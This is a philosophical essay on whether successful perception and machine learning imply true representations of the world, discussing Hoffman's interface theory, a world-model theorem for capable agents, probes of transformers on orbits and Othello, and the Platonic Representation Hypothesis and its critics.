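The no-miracles argument infers from the success of our theories that they are roughly true. People often reason the same way about perception, arguing that an animal that mistook cliffs for meadows would leave few descendants, so evolution must have given us eyes that show us roughly what is there. Laudan attacked the argument about science with historical cases, and the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators have attacked the one about perception with mathematics. Computer scientists have since asked the same question about machines, which are easier to study because researchers often build the machine's world and know exactly what is in it.

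### Seeing what pays

Suppose water holes contain 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water, each equally common. An animal goes thirsty if it finds too little and may drown if it finds too much, so the four quantities are worth 0, 6, 6 and 0 to it. The animal comes across two random water holes and chooses one. It can perceive a water hole only as red or green.

Suppose an animal chooses between two water holes and sees each one as either red or green. If it sorts them by quantity, holes with 1 or 2 units of water look red and holes with 3 or 4 look green. Both colors have an average payoff of 3, so seeing the color doesn't help the animal choose, and it averages 3. If it sorts them by payoff, holes with 1 or 4 units, which are worth 0, look red, and holes with 2 or 3, which are worth 6, look green. At least one of the two holes is green three times out of four, so this animal averages 4.5. Its descendants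 will replace those of the animal that sorts by quantity, even though it can't tell the smallest amount of water from the largest.

Hoffman's *interface theory of perception* generalises from cases like this. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains his comparison with a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored on different parts of the disk, and a desktop that showed their real locations would be useless. Hoffman thinks our senses likewise evolved to guide action and mostly hide what the world is like, and that even space and time may be part of the interface.

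The animal that sorts by payoff still tracks some truth. Its percept is green when the hole contains 2 or 3 units and red otherwise, so it depends on the facts, as the other animal's percept does, but it doesn't preserve the order of the quantities. Payoffs depend on the state of the world and the animal's needs, so a percept that follows payoffs must also follow some fact. If Hoffman is right, our perceptual categories may be nothing like the world's own, but it doesn't follow that our perceptions track nothing.

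### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

Hoffman is also one of the authors of the theorem that people usually cite for his view, which Prakash, Stephens and colleagues prove in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They assume that the world is in one of several states w, each with a known probability, and that each state has a payoff f(w). A fixed perceptual map, which may be noisy, turns states into percepts x. Two kinds of organism share the same map and know the same probabilities and payoffs. They differ in how they choose between percepts:

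- *Truth* finds the most probable state behind each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state pays best.
- *Fitness-only* averages the payoffs of all the states that could be behind a percept, weighted by their probabilities, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x), and chooses the percept with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two percepts.

| Food | How common | Payoff | Chance of percept A | Chance of percept B |
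|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Percept A most probably comes from food 2, which is worth 4, and percept B from food 3, which is worth 3. The Truth strategy therefore chooses A and earns 5 on average. But B comes from the rich food 1 a fifth of the time, compared with one time in thirteen for A. The Fitness-only strategy takes these probabilities into account, so it chooses B and earns 6.6 on average.

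The theorem is that, over all possible payoffs and probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. This lower bound is 50% with 5 percepts and 98% with 101. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against either kind of opponent, and better against at least one. In a large population, the dominant strategy then drives the other to extinction.

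The proof starts from the fact that Fitness-only, by definition, picks the percept with the highest expected payoff. Truth can therefore never do better, and will usually do worse if it picks a different percept. So Fitness-only can fail to dominate only when both strategies pick the same percept. Prakash and colleagues count n ways for this to happen out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, which gives a chance of 2/(n − 1), and they subtract this from 1.

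The first part is hard to dispute, since a rule that maximises expected payoff will not lose a contest for payoffs. The second part is weaker because it treats the two preferences as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If each percept nearly always comes from one particular state, the payoff of the most probable state is close to the average payoff, and the two strategies will nearly always agree. (The count also contains an error, since n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of *different* percepts. Unrelated preferences would agree with probability only 1/n, which would make the result stronger.) "All possible payoffs" also includes payoffs that vary wildly from one quantity to the next, which animals rarely meet.

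A more serious problem is that the strategies' names are misleading. An organism using Truth has the information that B sometimes comes from the best food, but ignores it. One using Fitness-only considers every state the world might be in, so it makes fuller use of what it knows about the world. The theorem shows that acting on your single best guess is a mistake. A doctor who checks the heart even though she thinks a chest pain is probably indigestion still cares about the truth.

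Prakash and colleagues reply that they don't believe perception is inference about the state of the objective world, and that they included this assumption in the model to meet their opponents on equal terms. The abstract of the 2021 version states that the theorem is conditional on it. They conclude that perceptual inference takes place among the organism's own representations, which need not share any structure with the world. But the theorem compares two ways of using one fixed perceptual map, so it can't show which maps would evolve. It also assumes a world whose states determine the payoffs, so it isn't an argument against a mind-independent world.

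### One pair of eyes for many goals

The water hole example supports the interface theory better than the theorem does, because its two animals have different perceptual maps and the one that sorts holes by payoff gets a higher payoff. But the example involves only one goal. Suppose the animals also need water for a second purpose, for which more is always better, so that a hole's payoff for that purpose is the quantity of water it holds.

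The animal that sorts by quantity finds at least one green hole three times out of four. Green holes contain 3.5 units on average and red ones 1.5, so it earns ¾ × 3.5 + ¼ × 1.5 = 3 units on average. For the animal that sorts by payoff, red and green holes both contain 2.5 units on average, so it earns 2.5. The table shows each animal's total earnings as the number of goals of this second type grows, with one choice per goal.

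| Goals that pay the quantity | Total, sorting by quantity | Total, sorting by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.5 |

With four such goals the animal that sorts by quantity wins. (An animal with four percepts would have no such trade-off. It would earn 4.5 on the first goal and 3.125 on each of the others.)

Berke and colleagues' main reply to Hoffman is that perception can't specialise in any one goal, because it serves many goals and doesn't change to suit the current one. Someone might want to know whether a stick would make good kindling, and a moment later whether it would make a good weapon, but the stick looks the same to them throughout. People also go on seeing the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal even after measuring them.

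They tested this with simulated evolution. Each world had 11 resources in a fixed order, and each of 1,000 agents saw every resource as either red or green. An agent chose between resources 100 times in each generation. It always knew which payoff function applied and could act differently for different ones, but the colour it saw for each resource stayed the same. Agents that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues called a way of seeing *veridical* if it preserved the order, so that one colour covered the low end and the other the high end. About 99% of the agents started with a non-veridical way of seeing.

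With a single payoff function, a veridical way of seeing became the most common one in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. The figure was 12% with 5 payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of payoff functions also mattered. With just two, about 10% of the simulations ended with veridical perception when the functions overlapped almost completely, 91% when they overlapped by half, and all of them when they barely overlapped. Berke and colleagues had also discarded every payoff function that only rises or only falls with quantity, like the second goal at the water hole, because such functions favor veridical perception too strongly.

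These results are impressive, but they depend on the assumption that perception can't adapt to the current goal. Berke and colleagues accept that psychologists still dispute this assumption, and they present their conclusion as conditional on it. They also suggest that the interface theory may be right about some animals, such as a dung beetle, which might have only one goal for its ball of dung.

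The simulations can't show that the order the agents end up respecting exists in the world independently of the payoffs. If we shuffled the 11 resources and all the payoff functions in the same way, the simulation would run exactly as before, but the winning agents would respect the shuffled order. So selection favours whatever order the payoffs vary smoothly along. A realist will say that payoffs vary smoothly with the quantity of water because of what water does to bodies, which makes quantity a natural way to sort water holes. That is plausible, but Berke and colleagues, like Hoffman's group before them, build this smooth variation into the simulation. They defend it by saying that there would be no reason to perceive a physical dimension that had no connection with payoffs.

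### Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

In robotics, Rodney Brooks took a view a little like Hoffman's. He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different tasks can't work this way.

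They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the whole state. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest list. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe how it would act for each goal can work out an estimate P̂ of each of these probabilities, with an error of at most

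|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one must handle goals about twice as long for the same bound to hold.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that reveal how its environment behaves. For example, a door might open on 70% of a robot's pushes, and we want to infer that rate from the robot's behaviour.

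1. The robot has to push the door ten times, returning to its starting point after each push. It can succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times.
2. The robot's actions reveal which of the two it is aiming for, and a good robot will aim for the more probable one.
3. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so the robot aims for that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches.
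4. The switch at 7 tells us that the door opens on about seven pushes out of ten. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

We could do this for every state and action, so the robot's choices together contain all the information needed to simulate its environment. This is true however engineers built the robot, even if no part of it looks like a model.

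A second theorem shows that agents with only immediate goals are different. They have to know which action is most likely to work in the next step, but not how likely it is to work. Even if such an agent always chose perfectly, an observer could learn nothing definite about the probabilities from its choices. This fits the simulations of evolution, in which creatures with simple needs could also get by with a poor picture of the world.

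Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 shows, under strong assumptions, that a controller which makes its environment as predictable as possible always acts the same way in the same state. Richens and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than what the theorem is supposed to show, which is that anything capable of controlling a system must be a model of it. A controller that did the same thing in *every* state could satisfy the theorem, and it would be odd to call that controller a model.

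### What the world-model theorem takes for granted

Richens and colleagues fix the set of states in advance. The agent observes these states, its goals are defined in terms of them, and the theorem concerns the probabilities of moving between them. The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent must get the world's behaviour right, as described by the states it was given. It doesn't show that the agent must discover those states, or that they are the only correct way to describe the world.

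Ernie and Maxi could each describe the robot's environment. Where Ernie lists a state in which the bag contains three objects, Maxi lists one in which it contains seven, and each transition has the same probability on both lists. The theorem is true on both descriptions, so it can't give us a reason to prefer one ontology to another when the two translate into each other exactly.

The theorem also leaves some causal questions open. Suppose that each state includes both the temperature of a room and the reading of a thermometer. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can plan perfectly with the transition probabilities without knowing whether, at a given moment, the temperature affects the reading or the reading affects the temperature. It would need to know this to cope with changes in the environment itself, such as someone holding a match to the thermometer. In an earlier paper,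 Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

A very capable agent can also badly misjudge the probability of rare events, including disasters. If a transition has a one in a thousand chance of occurring, an ideal agent that can handle goals of 51 steps may still be wrong about that probability by about 0.006, six times its true value.

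Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment. They also note that if we assume only that the agent acts sensibly by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. If a robot were consistently wrong about doors, the method would recover its false beliefs. The model's connection to the truth therefore comes from the competence assumption, which requires the agent to succeed in the real environment.

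They also left open what happens when an agent can't see the whole state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to this case. Partial observation makes the question of ontology harder, because several different accounts of what the hidden part of the world consists of may fit what the agent sees.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses this to motivate training language models to simulate the environments in which software agents work. This overstates the result. The original theorem doesn't directly apply to those environments, because they are not small, fixed sets of states that the agent can see in full.

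"World model" has become a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Such models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for the decisions at hand. Two accurate models could therefore have very little in common.

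### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing about gravity. Newton later explained the same orbits with laws that also applied to falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns such laws.

They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions in solar systems it had never seen.

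Vafa and colleagues used an *inductive bias probe* to see what the network had learned. Any system that learns from a few examples has to generalise to new cases, and how it does so shows which cases it treats as similar. In Newton's mechanics, the *state* of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which each answer was a simple function of this state, and trained a copy of the network a little further on each one. If the network had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

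Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple learning method that had been given the true states, it recovered Newton's law every time.

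The planets in these simulations are so light that their mass makes practically no difference to their orbits, so nobody could work out a planet's mass from its positions, and the test may have been unfair to the network. Vafa and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment, which used pairs of bodies with comparable masses. They also showed the network two of the correct answers for each system, which should make it easier to allow for the masses. The search then returned a simpler but still incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

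The network's force predictions seem to follow a new law for each sample. This counts against the pluralist objection that a network that is bad at forces might have a different and equally good ontology, since physicists can also describe orbits using energies. If it had, we would expect its force predictions to follow one unfamiliar law. Some of this variation may be noise, since a program that looks for a formula in bad predictions will find something. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a world model that someone has thought of in advance.

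Vafa and colleagues got a more informative result from networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The networks learned to choose legal next moves about 90% of the time or more. But when the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The probe also showed that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, much as the animal at the water hole grouped 1 unit with 4.

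On the probe, the transformer trained on Othello was about as good as an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. The networks that did worse on the probe also did worse at new tasks that depended on the board, such as working out which player had more pieces.

These findings are compatible with the theorem about capable agents. The networks only had to predict the next item in a sequence, and they could see all the earlier items, so they never needed to keep track of the board to plan several moves ahead. The findings show that nearly perfect prediction of one kind of thing is poor evidence of a correct model of what underlies it. The networks were also small by current standards, and their training data contained only coordinates or moves. A system that has to answer many kinds of question about orbits might well learn something closer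 to Newton's law, for the reason Berke and colleagues gave about perception.

### Whether training for coherence rules out truth

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that transformers are "coherence engines" and can't track truth at all. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so in their view it has only a "pseudo-ontology" of statistical associations. It places "Socrates" near "Athens" because the words occur together, and when it lacks good data, it invents something that sounds right. They present this as a reply to OpenAI, which they say blames such inventions on tests that reward guessing.

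Their evidence comes from a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. No false answers got through on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. This shows that the checking worked, but it is very little evidence about the language model. If a machine picked names at random, the same oracle would block all of its false answers too. The oracle would also block a geography professor's occasional mistakes, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't track the truth about rivers.

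The oracle compares answers with a database of statements that people wrote down, so it doesn't compare them with rivers either. If a database can connect a machine to the world, it isn't clear why other writing can't.

A system trained only to continue text can still produce outputs that depend on the facts. The main argument that such a system can't track truth rests on confusing what it is trained for with what its outputs depend on. A smoke alarm has no aim of being right about fires, but whether it sounds depends on whether there is smoke. Suppose a language model answers that the Danube flows through Vienna. It learned this from text that people wrote because the Danube does flow through Vienna. If the river had taken another course, they would have written something else, and the model would very probably have given a different answer. Most people know which river flows through Vienna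 in the same way.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that nothing in next-word prediction favours a truth over a falsehood that people repeat just as often. If everyone who writes about a battle copies the same wrong date, the model will repeat it. When a model makes up a life story for a scholar who never existed, its answer doesn't depend on any fact about that scholar. So a language model may track the truth about rivers but not about minor historians, and it makes little sense to ask whether it tracks truth in general.

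They also argue that a model can't learn when to say "I don't know", because it has no state of ignorance, only a verbal habit triggered by certain contexts. But a habit would be enough if it appeared mainly when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, and researchers can test that by counting how often it does. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that their model kept giving false answers even when encouraged to abstain. This is evidence that its habit was unreliable, but it doesn't show that every transformer's must be.

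## Do different minds and machines arrive at the same ontology?

If the world is already sorted into things and kinds, we might expect any learner that gets good enough at predicting it to sort it the same way. If capable learners kept arriving at different ontologies, that would be some evidence for pluralism. Philosophers used to have only humans and a few other animals to compare. Now there are also thousands of neural networks, and researchers can look inside them and compare how they organise what they have learned.

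*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. Huh and colleagues call the endpoint the *platonic representation*, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. On this hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the reality that casts them. They compare the idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, which Laudan argued against.

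### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input, which we can picture as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The dimensions of one network don't correspond to those of another, so we can't usefully compare the numbers directly. But each network puts some inputs close together and others far apart, and we can compare these patterns of distances.

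The main measure that Huh and colleagues use counts shared neighbours. For each input i, let N₁(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first network and N₂(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second. The score is the average over all inputs of

(number of inputs in both N₁(i) and N₂(i)) / k.

The comparison between an image network and a language network used captioned pictures. The image network received each picture, and the language network received only its caption. This invented example has six captioned pictures, and k is 2.

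| Picture | Nearest two, image network | Nearest two, language network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, goat | Dog, goat | 2 |
| Dog | Cat, goat | Cat, goat | 2 |
| Goat | Dog, cat | Tractor, dog | 1 |
| Tractor | Bus, train | Goat, dog | 0 |
| Bus | Train, tractor | Train, tractor | 2 |
| Train | Bus, tractor | Bus, tractor | 2 |

A tractor looks like a bus, but people write about tractors and goats together because both are found on farms. The networks share 9 of their 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.75.

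Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs, with k set to 10. The networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They also compared image networks with language networks on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks, even though it had learned from text alone. But the highest score was only 0.16, so the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

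### Why the shared target might be reality

There are several reasons to expect some convergence. Fewer representations will work for a network that has to do many tasks, because most ways of organising the data will fail at one task or another. Berke and colleagues made a similar point about perception. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

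None of this tells us what the networks are converging on. For that, Huh and colleagues give an argument about an idealised world:

1. The world is a series of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either.
2. One network learns to tell which pictures occur close together in time. It does best if the similarity it gives to pictures a and b is log(P(a | b) / P(a)), plus a constant. Here P(a | b) is the probability of a among the events close to b.
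3. Another network learns the same thing about descriptions. Since each description goes with exactly one picture, all the probabilities are the same.
4. So both networks end up with the same similarities, which reflect how events in the world go together.

Suppose lightning makes up 1% of all events but 20% of the events close to thunder. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. A network trained on images of lightning and one trained on text about it should both arrive at 3.

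Real data on colours provide some support. Huh and colleagues arranged colours once by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and once by how language networks had learned to use the words for them. Both arrangements roughly resembled the one from human perception.

They acknowledge that the first step is false of the real world. Thousands of pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and it is hard to imagine a picture that could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that networks will converge only to the extent that their inputs share information. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions led to a closer match between the image and language networks.

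The argument also assumes a division into events, much as the theorem about capable agents assumed a set of states. Huh and colleagues even allow an event to be anything that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. So the argument can show that networks learn the same statistics about a given set of events, but not that there is one correct way to divide the world into events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks resemble one another but objects that the supposed endpoint isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. That seems easy to fix, since they could converge to a representation *of* the statistics, but it is harder to get from shared statistics to a single ontology.

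### Similarity that comes from size

Better networks are usually bigger, and bigger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons for this.

The first is *width*, the number of dimensions d in a representation. A popular measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. When a space has many more dimensions than there are inputs, random points in it are all nearly the same distance apart. Two unrelated sets of random points therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances and get a high CKA score. If the points follow a bell curve in every dimension, the score expected by chance is about d/(d + n), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated sets would score about 0.5 if each had 1,024 dimensions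 and about 0.89 if each had 8,192.

Width hardly affects the count of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance score for this count is k/(n − 1), which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, in the test with captioned pictures. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance but still far from full agreement.

The second reason is *depth*. Each layer of a network has its own representation of the input. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks will match, so they often try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance alone.

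Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with the same procedure, called *permutation calibration*:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairs of pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times. If s was the best score over all pairs of layers, apply each shuffle to every layer and again take the best score.
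3. Find the threshold τ that no more than 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is not above τ.

The six pictures in the example fail this test. Of the 720 ways to arrange six captions, 72 give a score of 0.75, so chance alone would produce a score that high one time in ten. The threshold is also 0.75, so the calibrated score is zero, and six pictures are too few to show that the networks agree.

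They then applied the procedure to 204 pairs of image and language networks. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the quality of the language network, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | All pairs of inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
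| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Each input's 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | Each input's 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in global similarity largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours remained almost unchanged. All 204 pairs were still more alike than expected by chance, even on the global measures, but better language networks did not clearly share more global structure with the image networks. Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between neighbours match across networks, and for most pairs found no closer match than expected by chance. They therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

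*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this work as a sign that the evidence for the platonic hypothesis may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. That criticism is fair for the global measures. But Huh and colleagues relied mainly on shared neighbours, and had reported only a very weak trend with CKA, which is a global measure. Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the platonic one rather than refutes it, which seems right.

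Networks with different ontologies could still agree about neighbours. Suppose that one network represents a bag of coins by Ernie's count of objects and another by Maxi's. For bags of three, four and ten coins, Ernie's counts are 3, 4 and 10, and Maxi's are 7, 15 and 1,023. Both networks put the first two bags next to each other, and both make the bag of four the nearest neighbour of the bag of ten. With k set to 1 their score is a perfect 1, although they disagree about the distances and about how many objects there are. (Work on *natural latents* addresses the further question of when two learners' concepts must translate into each other.)

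### Networks trained on matter

Pictures and captions both come from people, so it would be useful to test networks that learn about something less human. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 networks, most built for chemistry, materials science or biology. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, others take the positions of its atoms, and others work with proteins.

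Networks that read strings resembled networks that work with atomic positions, and the match was closer than the best match between image and language networks. Among the networks for materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to the best network's. Edamadaka and colleagues take these results to suggest that the networks are learning a common representation of physical reality.

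But the networks' similarities depended heavily on their training data. On materials like those they had learned from, networks of different designs trained on the same data resembled each other more than networks of the same design trained on different data. If the structure of matter alone shaped the representations, the choice of data set shouldn't matter so much.

The results far from the training data are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. When the researchers gave materials networks large molecules unlike anything in their training, nearly all of them predicted the energies badly. Yet their representations contained almost the same information, and now clustered by network architecture instead of by training data. The networks had all fallen back on a similar representation that left out information needed to predict the energies, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

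*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the networks, and that we can hardly expect non-trivial alignment on inputs very unlike the training data. The agreement among the materials networks fits this, because it was trivial. This agreement also shows that convergence alone can't be a test of truth, since networks can become more alike by missing the same things.

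One network, MACE-OFF, was accurate on small molecules but only weakly resembled the other good networks. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they note that one of the other networks does much better on a more varied set. This counts against the explanation a pluralist might give, that MACE-OFF had learned a different and equally good ontology, though it is only one case.

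The data are also a problem, because most of the materials networks learned energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method based on quantum mechanics. Edamadaka and colleagues also measured accuracy against calculated energies. A network that reproduces these calculations more exactly will also reproduce their errors. So the better networks may be converging on matter, or partly on a method physicists use to describe it. Testing the networks against energies measured in a laboratory would help to tell which.

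### Shared constraints and the Umwelt

Learners could also resemble one another because they are in similar situations, without any of them approaching a single best representation. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as that animal perceives it, given its senses and what matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. A network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its design, data and task. The hypothesis is that two systems represent things alike to the extent that such constraints overlap.

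Human influence is a simple explanation for why image and language networks match. People took the photographs, chose what to photograph, named the categories and wrote the captions. Engineers also borrowed parts of the networks' design from the brain. Huh and colleagues mention a similar bias as a limitation of their evidence.

Bosch and colleagues argue that if every good system were approaching the same representation, the remaining differences should be random errors. In fact many of the differences follow a pattern:

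- *Between species.* Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans, and migratory birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field.
- *Between individuals.* Some people are colour-blind, and people who learn to read develop a region of the brain that responds to written words.
- *Between humans and networks.* Most conventionally trained image networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape.

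Many of these differences are useful to the animals that have them. More detail isn't always better. To process our whole field of view as sharply as its centre, we would need a brain about ten times the size, and we would be slow to notice predators.

These examples are good evidence that successful creatures don't all end up with the same representation, but much weaker evidence against a single correct ontology. Ultraviolet and red light both exist, and the same physics describes both, so a bee and a person could each have a different part of one accurate account. The examples would support pluralism only if the creatures' representations were all correct but could not be combined into one account.

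The platonic hypothesis is also more limited than the view that Bosch and colleagues criticize. Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems that do many tasks, and expect full convergence only when the inputs carry enough information. They accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience still wouldn't represent the world as we do. That is probably true, but partly because no brain can recover information its senses never pick up, and the platonic hypothesis already allows for that.

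The two sides still disagree about how much is universal. Bosch and colleagues grant that all animals may share a few basic representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which a bat can find by echo and a rat with its whiskers. They explain these as overlaps between many Umwelten. They also recommend pragmatism to cognitive scientists, who can study how goals and surroundings shape representations without deciding whether those representations correspond to objective truth. This is sensible advice, but it isn't an argument that no such truth exists.

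### Relations without an ideal object

*Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the measures compare only relations between inputs, and that the endpoint in the idealised world is only a statistic about which things occur together, neither of which requires an ideal object behind the data.

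The paper offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Chess, football and patience are all games, but it is hard to find one feature that all games share. They have a *family resemblance*, a network of overlapping similarities. On this reading, our categories are useful groupings like these, and pictures match words because people use words in dealing with what they see, within limits set by the physical world. The pattern that networks converge on would then reflect a human practice at one point in time, and that practice keeps changing.

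The negative half of this argument seems correct. A structural realist would accept relations alone, but might worry that Newman's objection makes them trivial. That objection depends on being free to choose both the relation and the pairing. Here each network has its own distances and the captions fix the pairing, so two networks can fail to match. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions to measure how much agreement arbitrary pairings would produce. A match well above that level is a nontrivial finding about the relations.

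The positive half is less convincing outside language. Edamadaka and colleagues found that networks for protein sequences and networks for protein structures matched nearly twice as closely as the best comparable cases for small molecules. Some of the protein networks had learned from both sequences and structures, which probably raised the scores. Physics connects a chain of amino acids with the shape it folds into, without the human practice that connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs. The Wittgensteinian reading does mention physical constraint, but for proteins that constraint seems to explain nearly all of the match. Both a realist and a pluralist who believes in an independent world can accept that.

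Even a close match may leave it unclear what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects the platonic hypothesis with what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. If a state of a network occurs when there is a dog and also when there is a fox in poor light, it might represent dogs, or it might represent dogs-or-foxes-in-poor-light. This question could remain open even if two networks' states matched exactly. The same problem arose for the smoke alarm, which might represent fire or smoke. The paper suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses its representations. That may settle what the system represents in many cases, but it also makes the answer depend partly on purposes, as the Umwelt hypothesis would lead us to expect.

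### What could separate the readings

Bosch and colleagues propose testing networks whose data, designs and goals are much less human, to find where the resemblance ends. For example, researchers could train one network on echoes like those a bat hears and another on photographs of the same places. If the two shared more neighbours as each became good at more tasks, this would support the platonic hypothesis, because nobody would have chosen the echoes' content to suit human categories. If networks kept forming separate groups based on their senses and goals, however capable they became, this would support the Umwelt hypothesis.

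Echoes carry no information about colour, so even the platonic hypothesis predicts an imperfect match. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how much of the mismatch could be due to missing information, because otherwise either could fit almost any result to its view.

Networks that predict the effects of actions would be another good test, because differences in bodies and goals should matter most there. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this extension as largely unexplored.

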